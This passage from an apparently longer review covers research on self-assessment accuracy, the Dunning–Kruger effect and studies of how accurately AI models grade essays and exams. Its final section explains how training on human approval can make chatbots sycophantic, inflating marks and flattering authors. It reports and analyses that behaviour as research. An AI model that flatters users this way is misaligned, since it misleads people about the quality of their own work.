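Studies that compare several judgements by the same person avoid the second problem. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants stated their confidence in their answers to a six-question test. Those who had practised without AI were more confident in a right answer than in one of their own wrong answers about 75% of the time, counting ties as half. Spotting a wrong answer is a different task from grading an essay, and the figure excludes everyone who got all the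 questions right or all of them wrong. Still, it fits Ward and colleagues' suspicion that people know more about how the quality of their own work varies than group correlations suggest.

### When self-ratings are more accurate

Zell and Krizan also compared correlations under different conditions:

| More accurate | r | Less accurate | r | Meta-analyses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific question | .28 | Global question | .18 | 7 |
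| Rating after the task | .29 | Rating before the task | .27 | 4 |
| Objective scoring | .30 | Subjective scoring | .22 | 4 for each |
| Familiar task | .32 | Unfamiliar task | .26 | 2 |
| Simple task | .32 | Complex task | .20 | 2 |

They did not test whether these differences were larger than chance would produce, and the last two rows rest on very little evidence. The gap between specific and global questions has the best support, and it is another reason to ask the student about her essay rather than about history in general. The gap between objective and subjective scoring is harder to interpret because supervisors and teachers also make mistakes, so part of it probably reflects errors in their scores.

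Language learning has several of the conditions that favour accurate self-rating. A learner who mispronounces a word or misunderstands a question often finds out within seconds, and vocabulary tests have right answers. People aren't told whether they correctly guessed that a stranger was lying, which may be why they rate their nonverbal skills least accurately. In the later language meta-analysis, the correlation also depended on the criteria learners used and whether they had training, so both can be used to improve accuracy.

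The history essay has a mix of these features. The question is specific and the student has written essays before, but the task is complex and a person judges the result.

### Too harsh or too lenient

On average, people rate themselves too high. Employees in Western samples rated their performance about a third of a standard deviation higher than their supervisors did. In the review of 160 articles, students overrated their work by about a fifth of a standard deviation. In a class marked out of 20 with a standard deviation of three, that is about 0.6 of a mark, which is small compared with the errors individual students make.

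Students who received feedback, had practice at self-assessment or knew the subject better overrated their work less. Schoolchildren also overrated their work less than university students did, although one might expect self-knowledge to improve with age.

The Madrid students, by contrast, marked their own work slightly lower than their instructor did. They wrote an essay after a seminar on academic writing. A few days later, each student reread it in front of a researcher and said aloud what mark out of 10 it deserved, without a rubric. The students' average mark was 6.67 and the instructor's was 7.01, for a mean error of −0.345. Pinedo and colleagues call this difference significant, but their test statistic (t = −1.918) gives a two-sided p-value of about .058, just above the usual .05 threshold, so the students may not have been harsh as a group.

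They suggest that experience and low stakes made these students more modest, since the self-scores didn't affect anyone's grade. But the larger review found less overrating when the assessment was not meant as practice, which suggests that higher stakes make students more modest. Students may also be reluctant to tell a researcher in person that their essay deserves a 9.

The individual errors are more informative than the average error. About 48 of the 112 students came within a point of the instructor's mark, but the errors had a standard deviation of 1.90, which gives limits of agreement of roughly −4.1 to +3.4 on a ten-point scale. The instructor's marks had a standard deviation of 1.82, so giving every student a 7 would have come slightly closer to them than the students' own scores did. The students' scores still contained some information, since they had a correlation of .246 with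 the instructor's marks.

Errors also depended on how good the essay was. Students with marks below 6 overrated themselves by 1.17 on average, those in the middle underrated themselves by 0.77, and those with 8 or more underrated themselves by 2.02. Much of this happened because self-ratings covered a narrower range than the instructor's marks. Based on the correlation between the two sets of scores and the spread of each, an essay that the instructor marked 5 would get about 6.4 from its author on average, and one marked 9 would get about 7.

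*Comparison of self and simulated patient assessments* (Roshal, Chefitz and colleagues, 2021) covered 172 first-year medical students who each interviewed an actor playing a patient. Students and actors answered the same five questions about the student's manner. Their ratings were similar on four of them, including friendliness and careful listening. The fifth was whether the student had encouraged the patient to ask questions and answered them clearly. Actors rated the student inadequate on this in 23.3% of cases, while students rated themselves inadequate in 5.3%.

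This looks like leniency on one particular skill, and Roshal and colleagues interpret it that way. But only 75 of the 172 students rated themselves, and the ratings were anonymous, so nobody could compare a student's rating with the one her own patient gave her. The students who replied may have been the better ones. Some may have run out of time, since each interview lasted only 15 minutes. The actors' ratings were not neutral either, as older actors gave lower scores on every question. The two groups gave similar ratings overall, but the study provides little evidence of whether any individual student knew how she had done.

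### Are self-critical people more accurate?

A student who is always hard on herself might have high standards and judge quality well, or she might just subtract three marks from every rating. Telling these apart requires measuring both her average error and how much her errors vary. There is little evidence on this, and the best comes from the interviews in Madrid.

Of the 40 students who had clearly underrated their essays, 31 attributed it to a pessimistic view of themselves, often mentioning perfectionism or a critical nature. None of the 24 who had overrated theirs gave that reason. The students gave their explanations after seeing the instructor's mark, which weakens them as evidence that perfectionists are too harsh. Someone who has just learned that she marked herself two points too low has a reason to say that she is too hard on herself. A student with the same personality and a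 weaker essay might have given herself the same mark, found that the instructor agreed, and had nothing to explain.

The questionnaires are better evidence because they don't depend on hindsight about the mark. One scale measured how far students manage their motivation and emotions in ways that help them learn. High scorers underrated their essays by 0.72 on average, while low scorers had a mean error of about zero. The two groups' errors varied about equally (standard deviations of 1.86 and 1.89), so the high scorers were harsher but no more consistent. The difference in mean error was small and only just significant (p = .048). The scale also does not measure perfectionism, although about half the high scorers described themselves as pessimistic about their work.

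Accuracy was not significantly related to another scale, which included poor handling of stress, or to confidence in one's academic writing. Neither result rules out an effect of anxiety, which the study did not measure directly.

Some students stood by their low marks. One, who had given his essay a 7, told the interviewer that the instructor's 9 was too high because the text was poorly connected and some sentences were badly constructed. He may have been right about the sentences, but he disagreed with the instructor about how much such faults should lower the mark. A self-critical person can notice real faults and still give the wrong mark.

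### The Dunning–Kruger effect

Among the Madrid students, weak performers overrated themselves and strong ones underrated themselves. This pattern is usually called the Dunning–Kruger effect. In 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning gave undergraduates tests of logic, grammar and humour. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average, meaning they did better than 12% of the group, but placed themselves at the 62nd.

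Kruger and Dunning proposed that recognising a good argument takes much the same skill as making one, so people who lack the skill do badly and can't tell that they have. Strong performers underrate their standing because they overestimate how much everyone else knows.

Low performers commonly overrate themselves, while high performers underrate themselves. In *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, the bottom quarter of participants overrated themselves by 37 percentile points and the top quarter underrated themselves by 20. Researchers disagree about whether this pattern needs a psychological explanation.

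Suppose that everyone in a group has equally good insight. Self-placements correlate at .3 with actual percentiles, the two have the same spread, and people place themselves at the 60th percentile on average, because most of us think we are slightly better than average. The expected self-placement is then

self-placement = 60 + 0.3 × (actual percentile − 50)

which gives these averages:

| Quarter | Actual percentile | Self-placement | Error |
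|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 49 | +36 |
| Second | 37.5 | 56 | +19 |
| Third | 62.5 | 64 | +1 |
| Top | 87.5 | 71 | −16 |

The errors at the top and bottom are close to those in the meta-analysis, even though everyone in this example is equally good at judging themselves. When self-ratings correlate only weakly with performance, the best and worst performers tend to have less extreme self-ratings, an effect called regression to the mean. People also tend to flatter themselves, which adds ten points to everyone's self-rating and makes the error look larger at the bottom than at the top.

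According to *Statisticians React to the News*, published by IASE, an association of statistics educators, Ed Nuhfer and colleagues reproduced the famous graph with random data. The meta-analysis cites the fact that accuracy varied with the task and the timing of the estimate as evidence of a psychological cause. This evidence is weak because anything that changes the correlation also changes the size of the errors among the best and worst performers.

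### Replies to the statistical objection

One of the replies in Dunning (2022), *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, concerns luck. A student who has a bad day in an exam may land in the bottom quarter and seem to have overrated herself, even if her estimate of her ability was fair. Feld and colleagues avoided this problem by sorting economics students by their grades in earlier courses, then comparing their estimates with their results in a new exam. The effect shrank somewhat but remained. Other studies that corrected for noise in the test had similar results.

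This answers only part of the objection. As the blog Replication Index argues about an earlier version of the reply, an unreliable test is a minor source of the problem. The pattern would still appear with a perfectly reliable test if self-ratings correlated weakly with it. The example above still works if luck has no effect on the percentiles.

A better approach is to test directly whether weak performers are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Jansen and colleagues did this in 2021 with two studies, one of logic and one of grammar, each with more than 3,500 people. They compared computer models of how people might estimate their own performance. In the model that fitted best, low performers were worse at judging whether each answer was correct. Unlike a graph of four averages, this comparison can separate a difference in insight from a weak correlation that applies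 to everyone.

Dunning also cites a study of 95 medical students who took a test in resuscitation. Of the 36 who failed, only three realised it before watching a video of themselves, and 17 did afterwards. This doesn't show that weak students have less insight than strong ones. If hardly anyone expects to fail, those who pass will usually be right about their result and those who fail will usually be wrong, however much insight they have. The effect of the video suggests that some of the students could recognise a bad performance once they saw it from outside.

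His reply about misconceptions is more persuasive. Some people confidently say that £100 will be worth £200 after 20 years at 5% compound interest, because they add £5 a year. The right answer is £265. People with no theory of how interest works are more aware that they don't know. If the overconfidence of weak performers depends on whether they hold a mistaken theory, regression to the mean can't fully explain it.

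Two critics, Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), designed their own test, using data from 929 people. They checked whether self-ratings of intelligence were more scattered among people with low scores, and whether the relationship between self-ratings and scores was curved. Either would suggest that insight differs with ability. They found that people misjudged their intelligence to the same degree at every level of ability. In a 2023 comment, Hiller argues that this result probably came from how they converted people's answers into IQ points. They had spread the answers evenly along the scale, although IQ scores follow a bell curve, so this test doesn't settle the matter either.

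Regression to the mean probably produces much of the pattern, but weak performers probably also have somewhat poorer insight, at least on tests of logic and grammar. Dunning adds that the misjudgements are real whatever causes them. Among more than 1,100 medical students, those who got a D+ or lower in an exam had expected a B− on average, an error that could matter to their patients.

But it doesn't help the history student much to know that strong performers underrate themselves, because she doesn't know whether she is one. All she has is her own rating. The IASE article recommends plotting actual scores against predicted ones, instead of the other way round, and this is also the more useful direction for her. In the same imaginary group, the formula becomes

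expected actual percentile = 50 + 0.3 × (self-placement − 60)

People who place themselves at the 30th percentile are actually at the 41st on average, so they are too harsh. Those who place themselves at the 90th are much too generous, since their average is the 59th. Self-ratings go from too harsh to too generous at about the 46th percentile. The Madrid figures are similar. A student who gave her essay 5 out of 10 could expect about 6.4 from the instructor, while one who gave hers an 8 could expect about 7.5.

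A very low self-rating is therefore likely to be too low, even when the person giving it isn't especially self-critical. This depends on the correlation between self-ratings and performance being weak. It is also true only on average, since some people who think their essay is terrible are right.

### Rating work done with AI help

When someone solves a problem with a chatbot, the answer and any judgement of how well it went depend on both the tool and the person. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people use ChatGPT to answer 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test, sending it at least one message per question. On average, participants got 12.98 questions right but thought they had got 16.50 right.

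An earlier sample of people who had worked without AI averaged 9.45, so the tool seems to have helped. But ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, slightly better than the people using it, and participants believed it would have scored 17.74. They overestimated their own scores by a similar amount, and many said they had trusted ChatGPT's answers. People who copy an answer from a source they overrate will probably overrate the answer too.

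The participants could barely tell which of their answers were wrong. Their average confidence was 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one from the same person, the right one had the higher confidence about 62% of the time. *Designing Against Deskilling* found a figure of 75% for people who had practised without AI, but it used different questions, so the gap may have nothing to do with AI.

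The second experiment had a proper comparison group and promised people a bonus for estimating their scores accurately. With AI, 245 people scored 13.31 on average and estimated 17.13. Without it, 207 people scored 9.71 and estimated 13.62. The overestimates were nearly equal, at 3.82 and 3.91, because AI raised scores and estimates by similar amounts. The experiment therefore does not support Aalto University's headline, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, since people without AI overestimated theirs just as much.

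Fernandes and colleagues also report that the Dunning–Kruger effect disappeared with AI. Their model gives each group two values, a bias that raises everyone's estimates and a "noise" value that, when above 1, pulls those estimates towards the middle. The noise was 1.78 in the earlier sample without AI and 1.01 with AI. Because everyone in a group shares the same noise value, it measures how compressed the group's estimates are and can't show whether weaker participants had less insight than stronger ones.

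The raw scores suggest a disappearance less clearly. In the first experiment, the lowest-scoring group overestimated their scores by about 4.5 questions and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. Strong performers no longer underrated themselves, but they had little opportunity to, because everyone in the top group got exactly 16 right and participants expected ChatGPT to get nearly 18.

Another widely repeated finding, that people who know more about AI are more overconfident, is based on a correlation of .21 between overestimation and self-reported technical understanding of AI. The correlations with practical use and critical appraisal were too small to be significant. Because all three were measured by questionnaire, people who rate their knowledge of AI generously may be the same people who rate their test scores generously. The experiments also used a version of ChatGPT from May 2024, and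 people would have much less room to overestimate their scores with a tool that gets nearly every question right.

*Designing Against Deskilling* tested whether practising with AI distorts people's view of what they can do without it, and found no detectable effect. Participants predicted their scores on the six-question test, and on average they guessed too low in every condition. Those who had practised without AI guessed 0.93 of a question too low and those who had practised with it 0.53 too low, a difference that could easily be chance. People can apparently overrate work they did with a chatbot but underrate what they could do alone, although no single experiment here measured both.

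AI also makes effort a less reliable clue to quality. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people could use AI on each of four tasks. They used it more often than people said they would when asked, especially on easy versions of the tasks, where there was no evidence that it saved them time or effort. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) uses the term "metacognitive decoupling" for a wider problem: when AI contributes, the quality of the work, the person's skill and the person's self-rating can stop matching. If the student had let a chatbot rewrite half her essay, her memory of how hard it was to write would be an even worse guide to the mark it deserved.

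## How accurately AI models rate work when the author is unknown

A model rating an essay blind can't be sycophantic, because it can't tell whether the author is proud or ashamed of the essay. If the student had pasted in her history essay without mentioning herself, the chatbot might not have suggested 17, but its mark could still have been far from the examiner's.

### University essays

The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (May 2026) describes a test similar to her case. A team of psychologists and AI researchers collected 761 psychology essays that 125 students had submitted for real assessments at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan universities. Three AI models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, marked the essays out of 100. The team compared these marks with the official ones, which examiners had moderated.

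The models had better instructions than most students would write. The simplest prompt was one sentence describing the model as an experienced examiner at the university. The fullest added the whole rubric, the expected spread of marks and a request to justify parts of the evaluation before giving a mark. The team tried the prompts on 153 of the essays, picked the best one for each model and used it on all 761.

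British universities group marks into classes, with a first usually starting at 70, a 2:1 at 60 and a 2:2 at 50. The AI marks fell in the same class as the examiners' 63% of the time for Cambridge essays, 53% for Nottingham and 35% for Manchester Metropolitan. The team suspects that these rates differ because Cambridge marks covered the narrowest range and Manchester Metropolitan's the widest. When most essays are 2:1s, a rater can often match the examiners by giving every essay 65, so the higher rate doesn't mean that the models understood the Cambridge essays better. Even two examiners wouldn't match 100% of the time, because a 69 and a 70 count as a mismatch.

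On average, every model gave several points less than examiners to essays the examiners had marked 75, and several points more to essays they had marked 50. AI and human marks agreed most often in the upper 50s and low 60s. Alexandru Marcoci, one of the researchers, points out that this makes AI marks least accurate where they matter most, at the boundaries between a first and a 2:1 or a pass and a fail.

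Asking a second chatbot wouldn't help the student much. The three models' marks were much closer to each other than to the examiners', so two chatbots that both give a mark of 62 may be making the same mistake.

### Range compression

Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, found much stronger compression in 50 first-year bioscience essays. ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant marked each essay on seven criteria, and the researchers combined these into an overall mark out of 100. The predicted AI mark was only 0.038 higher for each extra mark from the human marker, so it was about 66 for an essay the human had given 50 and about 67 for one given 80.

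The narrower spread of the AI marks can't alone explain a slope that low. If the AI marks had followed the human marks perfectly but been half as spread out, the slope would have been 0.5. Kay and colleagues conclude that the models may broadly tell better essays from weaker ones, but judging by their figures, the models seem to have barely done so.

The human marks may partly explain this compression. Only one academic marked each essay, and the researchers chose the 50 essays to cover a wide range of that person's marks. Unusually high marks often partly reflect generous marking, and unusually low ones harsh marking. Because of regression to the mean, any independent rater, human or AI, will seem to compress the range when compared with the same single set of marks used to sort the essays. This also affects the Cambridge results, although moderation should reduce it.

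*LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) has the same difficulty. It tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 4 Scout on school and university essays. Most of the models overrated essays with low human scores and underrated those with high ones, but the study measured each error against the same human score it had used to sort the essays.

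Sunkavalli avoided this problem by using American school essays that two trained raters had scored independently. Sorting the essays by the first rater's score and measuring the AI's errors against the second rater's score kept the first rater's chance errors out of the comparison. All 11 models tested still compressed the range on two of the four essay topics. They didn't compress it on the third, and on the fourth, a set of long stories, they generally spread the scores out more than the human raters did. Range compression by AI models is therefore real, but it depends on the task, and studies without a second human score probably exaggerate it.

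Nobody is sure what causes it, but Kay and colleagues suspect the wording of rubrics, which often separate the top marks by a single adjective, such as "excellent" or "outstanding". Experienced markers have learned roughly what each word means in their department, whereas a model given only the rubric lacks that information.

### Severity

Most of Sunkavalli's audit concerns how harsh different models are. Sunkavalli pre-registered it, which means fixing the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data, although the dated record of this is the author's own. Twelve models scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All but one of them also scored 1,400 of the American essays, which brings the total to 2,377. Each model scored every essay three times and returned only numbers, with no space to reason first. These are the results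 for the Brazilian essays:

| Model | Mean error | Correlation with human score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | .50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | .50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | .53 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | .49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | .51 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | .51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | .51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | .55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | .52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | .56 |
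| Nova Lite | −148 | .47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | .53 |

The correlations are all between .47 and .56, but the most lenient and the harshest model are 219 points apart. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation, yet it scored essays 147 points too low on average. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays would pass on the human score but fail on Nova Lite's.

The human scores for these essays are not a strong reference. They came from websites where students submit practice essays for correction, and each essay has only one set of scores, with no information about who gave them. The correctors may have been generous, in which case the models were less harsh than they look, but the 219-point gap between models doesn't depend on the correctors' scores.

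The American essays provide a better standard for judging the models, because the two trained raters' mean scores differed by about 1% of the scale on average. All 11 models scored the essays lower than these raters did in each of the four sets. Averaged over the sets, the gap was between 12% and 31% of the scale, depending on the model. The models were better at ranking the essays. The best model's scores had a correlation of .51 to .69 with one rater's, depending on the set, compared with .62 to .77 for the second rater's scores. In one set, the best model's correlation was higher than the second rater's.

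A good AI model can rank school essays nearly as well as a trained rater and still give scores that are much too high or too low overall. Anchoring its scores to human ones removes much of that error, but a student at home with one essay has no human scores to use.

### Repeated scoring and new versions

People who distrust a single AI mark often ask again and take the average. This makes the score steadier but doesn't correct a consistent bias. If a model's scores for an essay vary around 480 and experts would give it 600, the average of a hundred runs will still be close to 480.

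Sunkavalli's estimates imply that averaging repeated runs of the same model helps only a little. A single score typically differs by about 98 points from the average score such models would give the same essay. Averaging three runs reduces this difference to about 92 points, and averaging an unlimited number would reduce it only to 88. The remaining difference comes from the model's overall severity and its particular reaction to that essay, which persist from run to run. The difference from the experts' score could be larger still, since 11 of the 12 models scored below the human reference.

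Much of the variation between runs also came from a setting called temperature, which controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one. Setting it as low as possible removed 38% to 100% of the variance between runs, depending on the model, but the models still rated work about as harshly as before.

The models also compared poorly with human raters. In three of the four American sets, even the best model's scores, averaged over three runs, had larger errors than expected from the two trained raters' scores.

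Other studies also found AI marks fairly repeatable. In Kay and colleagues' study, ChatGPT-4o's overall marks had an intraclass correlation of .97 across five runs. However, it gave nearly the same mark to essays that the human marker had scored 30 marks apart.

A model's severity can change overnight when its maker releases a new version. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models:

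| Change of model | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

A student who scored one practice essay with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the next with 4.6 could see her mark fall by 133 points without writing any worse. The shifts have no common direction, even between versions of the same model. Agreement with human scores, measured by weighted kappa, also clearly changed in four of the five pairs. Sunkavalli had predicted that agreement would stay the same while severity changed, so that anyone checking only agreement would miss the change. All the models ran on one company's servers, so changes to its software may have contributed to the shifts. This makes little difference to a user, who gets the model and the software together. Claude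 Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through the study.

### Halo

The audit doesn't settle whether AI models show more halo than people. In Sunkavalli's pre-planned comparison, the average correlation among sub-scores after accounting for ability was .26 for the AI models and .15 for trained human raters, which narrowly met the criterion for excess halo.

But the AI figure came from Brazilian essays, and the human figure came from American essays scored on different criteria. Sunkavalli therefore had the models score two of the American sets on the human raters' criteria, and the result reversed. In one set, the typical model's figure was .19, while the two human raters' figures were .36 and .47. In the other, the typical model's figure was .37, and the raters' were .53 and .59.

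The second comparison is fairer, but its results depend heavily on which raters are analysed together. When Sunkavalli analysed the human raters alone, their figures were between 0 and .26. Analysing the same scores together with the AI models' scores raised the human figures to between .36 and .59. The measure is therefore weak evidence about which raters have more halo, and Sunkavalli treats the question as open.

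*Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) examined AI scores for 3,041 answers to computer science questions from a Spanish university. The models scored coverage, reasoning and terminology separately, but these scores correlated with each other at between .82 and .99. When two scores correlate at .99, the second adds almost no information. The instructor gave only one overall grade, so it is unknown how closely a person's separate scores would have matched.

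### Length, vocabulary and small mistakes

The Cambridge team found that all three of its models were too sensitive to features of language. The models gave higher marks to longer essays and those with a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences, even though these features often have little to do with academic standards.

Mathew and colleagues found an apparently opposite pattern. Their models overrated short, underdeveloped essays and underrated longer ones with small mistakes. The two findings may be compatible, because length is a better sign of quality in school essays than in university essays. Among the American school essays, those that humans scored highly were much longer than those they scored poorly, since a child who writes only a few lines hasn't developed an argument. University essays usually have a word or time limit, and a longer one isn't necessarily better. A model that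 gave length the same moderate weight everywhere would overvalue it at university and undervalue it at school. Neither group tested this explanation. Range compression alone would also produce the school result, because the short essays were mostly weak.

The finding about mistakes is more tentative. Mathew and colleagues read essays that the AI and humans had scored very differently. Even those with the maximum human score contained errors, mostly in spelling, that often came up in the models' feedback. The human raters apparently overlooked these errors because the arguments were good. The researchers say existing datasets can't test this idea. If it is right, a student who corrects her spelling before submitting an essay may gain more marks from a chatbot than from an examiner.

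### Short answers and handwritten exams

AI models' ratings come much closer to experts' when the models can compare the work with a model answer. *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading* (Sidali, Soret and colleagues, 2026) used 902 answers by medical students in Paris to 12 questions about the liver and digestive system. Three doctors gave each answer 0, half a mark or a full mark, and their majority mark was the reference. Six AI models received the question, examples of correct answers and any grading guidelines.

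| Comparison | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| One doctor and another | .90 to .92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and the majority | .88 to .90 |
| "GPT-4o3" (presumably OpenAI's o3) and the majority | .82 to .89 |
| GPT-5 and the majority | .77 to .79 |
| Mistral Pro and the majority | .56 to .63 |
| GPT-4.5 and the majority | .54 |
| GPT-4o and the majority | .29 to .31 |

Sidali and colleagues describe the best two models as near human level. This is slightly generous, because a majority verdict is easier to agree with than one doctor's grades. The doctors' agreement with the majority was between .95 and .97, but this favours the doctors because each one's vote counted towards the majority. A fair figure for a doctor is probably between that and the doctors' agreement with one another, which would put Claude Sonnet 4 a little below a typical doctor.

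The choice of model mattered far more here than that small gap. GPT-4o, which students had been using widely not long before, did very badly on the same answers with the same instructions. Some of the difficulty also came from the questions, since four of the five questions on which the doctors agreed least were also among the worst for the two best models.

The three models Zhao and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, also had an ideal answer for each question. Their scores correlated with the instructor's at .79 to .82, well above the .47 to .56 for the Brazilian essays, although the two sets of human scores may not be equally reliable. All three models did best on questions about software testing, where there is a procedure to describe, and had more trouble with questions about system design, which have several defensible answers.

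One drawback of an ideal answer is that it makes it easy to check only whether a student mentioned the right things, which a student can do without understanding them. On answers that earned 2 out of 10 or less, the instructor's comments pointed out a misconception about 31% of the time, and the models' comments did so only 5% to 7% of the time. Zhao and colleagues counted these comments by searching for words such as "incorrect", so the figures are rough, but the gap is large.

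A model made the same kind of mistake when marking a handwritten exam. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on scans of a computer graphics exam at a Saudi university, with answers in Arabic and English. On 20 papers marked out of 20, the AI's totals correlated with the human totals at .97. The mean error was +0.68 of a mark and the mean absolute error was 0.85.

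Those figures are far better than any of the essay results, partly because five of the 20 marks were for multiple-choice questions, where the AI and the human agreed on 99 of 100 answers. The total also adds up many small scores, so errors on different questions can cancel out, which can't happen when an essay gets a single mark. Agreement was lower on questions that asked students to analyse something or to judge between two arguments, with weighted kappas of .67 and .65. On two questions about bad advice from a friend, it fell to .26 and .15, because the AI had given marks for correct definitions of technical terms when the student hadn't dealt with the advice.

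The human grades used as the reference all came from AlGhamdi, who taught the course. AlGhamdi graded the papers without seeing the AI's grades, then compared the two sets and reviewed the larger disagreements. Before the final statistics were calculated, AlGhamdi raised eight human grades to match the AI's and overruled seven AI grades. Each change may have been correct, but the published agreement between the human and AI grades is probably higher than the original agreement.

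### Why AI marks are sometimes harsh and sometimes lenient

Claude Opus 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays about 15% of the scale too low and the American ones 18% too low, but the Saudi exams 3% too high. On the Cambridge team's psychology essays, its scores were too high or too low depending on the quality of the essay. A general claim that AI models grade harshly or leniently is therefore unlikely to hold for other sets of essays.

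AI models were most consistently lenient when rating speech. In *Pronunciation assessment in foreign language learning*, Choi (2026) recorded 60 Korean schoolgirls reading English aloud on three occasions. Three experienced teachers and ChatGPT-4o scored the readings on eight criteria using a seven-point scale, and ChatGPT's average was higher on all eight. This was partly because the teachers marked unfamiliar words that students skipped as errors, while ChatGPT scored only the words they said. However, the ratings weren't strictly blind. The students read directly to ChatGPT in a chat that continued for 12 weeks and included their profiles, so part of the leniency may have come from ChatGPT having information about the students.

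The table gives the mean errors as a percentage of the available range. Where there are two figures, they are the lowest and highest across models, prompts or criteria.

| Study | Work | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Sunkavalli | Brazilian practice essays | −19% to +3% |
| Sunkavalli | American school essays | −31% to −12% |
| Kay and colleagues | Bioscience essays, overall mark | −4% to +7% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Computer science answers | −6% to +13% |
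| AlGhamdi | Handwritten exam | +3% |
| Choi | English pronunciation | +10% to +27% |

Part of the variation comes from the human scores that the models are compared with. Mathew and colleagues used some of the same American essays as Sunkavalli, and most of their models also gave lower scores than the human raters. AlGhamdi cites a third study of essays from that collection, by Wang and colleagues, with the same result. When many different models look harsh next to the same raters, the raters may have been generous, perhaps making allowances because the writers were schoolchildren. Mathew and colleagues told the models which school year the children were in, but this improved agreement only in some cases, so such allowances can't be the whole explanation.

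How the model is prompted also affects its marks. When Kay and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4o each essay in a new chat, its average was 1.2 marks above the human marker's, a difference that could be due to chance. When it marked all 50 essays in one long chat, its average was 7.1 marks above the human marker's. The same change moved GPT-5.1 Instant's average from 3.6 marks below the human marker's to 7.3 above. The researchers couldn't explain the rise. A student who has draft after draft marked in the same chat might see a similar rise and think that she is improving.

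A more specific rubric can remove an AI model's leniency. AlGhamdi describes a study by Morjaria and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4 scored medical students' answers up to half a point too high on a five-point scale. The difference disappeared when the model used a rubric written for each question.

Errors on separate criteria can also go in opposite directions and partly cancel out in the total. Depending on the prompt, ChatGPT-4o gave the bioscience essays up to 16 marks too many for content and 8 too few for presentation. So an overall mark close to the examiner's may come with misleading advice about what to fix.

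Models differ when given the same prompt and the same answers. In Zhao and colleagues' study, on average, DeepSeek was half a mark too harsh out of 10, Qwen was 1.3 marks too lenient and Gemini was almost exactly right. But on one topic DeepSeek was lenient and Qwen was much more lenient than on the rest, so a model's usual tendency does not reliably predict the error in its next mark.

Jiao, Song and Lee (2026), in *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring*, compared ten models with expert raters on two kinds of writing task. The models were ChatGPT 3.5, 4 and 4o, OpenAI o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5, 1.5 Pro and 2.0, and DeepSeek V3 and R1. ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally did well, but Jiao and colleagues did not rank the models because their sample was small.

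Newer models aren't reliably more accurate either. Mathew and colleagues found no steady improvement between generations, and GPT-5 agreed less with the Paris doctors than Claude Sonnet 4 did. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which are newer than any of the models above, were both too lenient in Kiuchi and colleagues' counselling study. Someone with a new model has to test it on work that experts have already scored just to learn whether its marks are usually too high or too low.

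## How AI ratings change when the author is the one asking

The student got her 17 in a chat where she was both the essay's author and the person reading the reply. Blind tests can't show whether this raised her mark. To find out, a researcher has to give a model the same work twice and change only the information about the author.

### How training on approval can reward flattery

Developers first train a language model to continue text, then use people's preferences to turn it into a chatbot. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes two replies to the same request and a person picks the better one. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices by giving each reply a number, r:

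P(people choose A over B) = 1 / [1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))]

Finally, they adjust the chatbot so that its replies earn higher rewards.

Suppose an essay deserves 14. Reply A gives it 14 and lists its faults, while reply B praises it and gives it 17. The people choosing between the replies may not know what the essay deserves, and B is more pleasant to read, so 60% of them pick B. The reward model learns to score B 0.41 higher than A.

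Training can turn this mild preference into a strong habit. Developers usually add a penalty, with strength β, for drifting from the original model. In theory, the best chatbot under this penalty has e^(0.41/β) times the original model's odds of writing B rather than A. If β is 0.1 and the original model wrote both replies equally often, the chatbot will write B 98% of the time.

Some evidence suggests that real preferences have this bias. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), analysed choices between replies that Anthropic had collected. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one. *Position* (2026),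 a paper arguing for models that serve users' well-being, adds that when people reward affirmation, a model can learn to treat comforting someone as the same thing as agreeing with them.

Researchers disagree about how much this stage of training contributes to sycophancy. Perez and colleagues found sycophancy in models that had only learned to continue text, but the result did not hold for OpenAI's models of that kind. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which tests models across the stages of training, disputes the usual explanation. Some flattery could well come from ordinary text, because people are usually polite to authors. If so, better preference data alone would not remove it.

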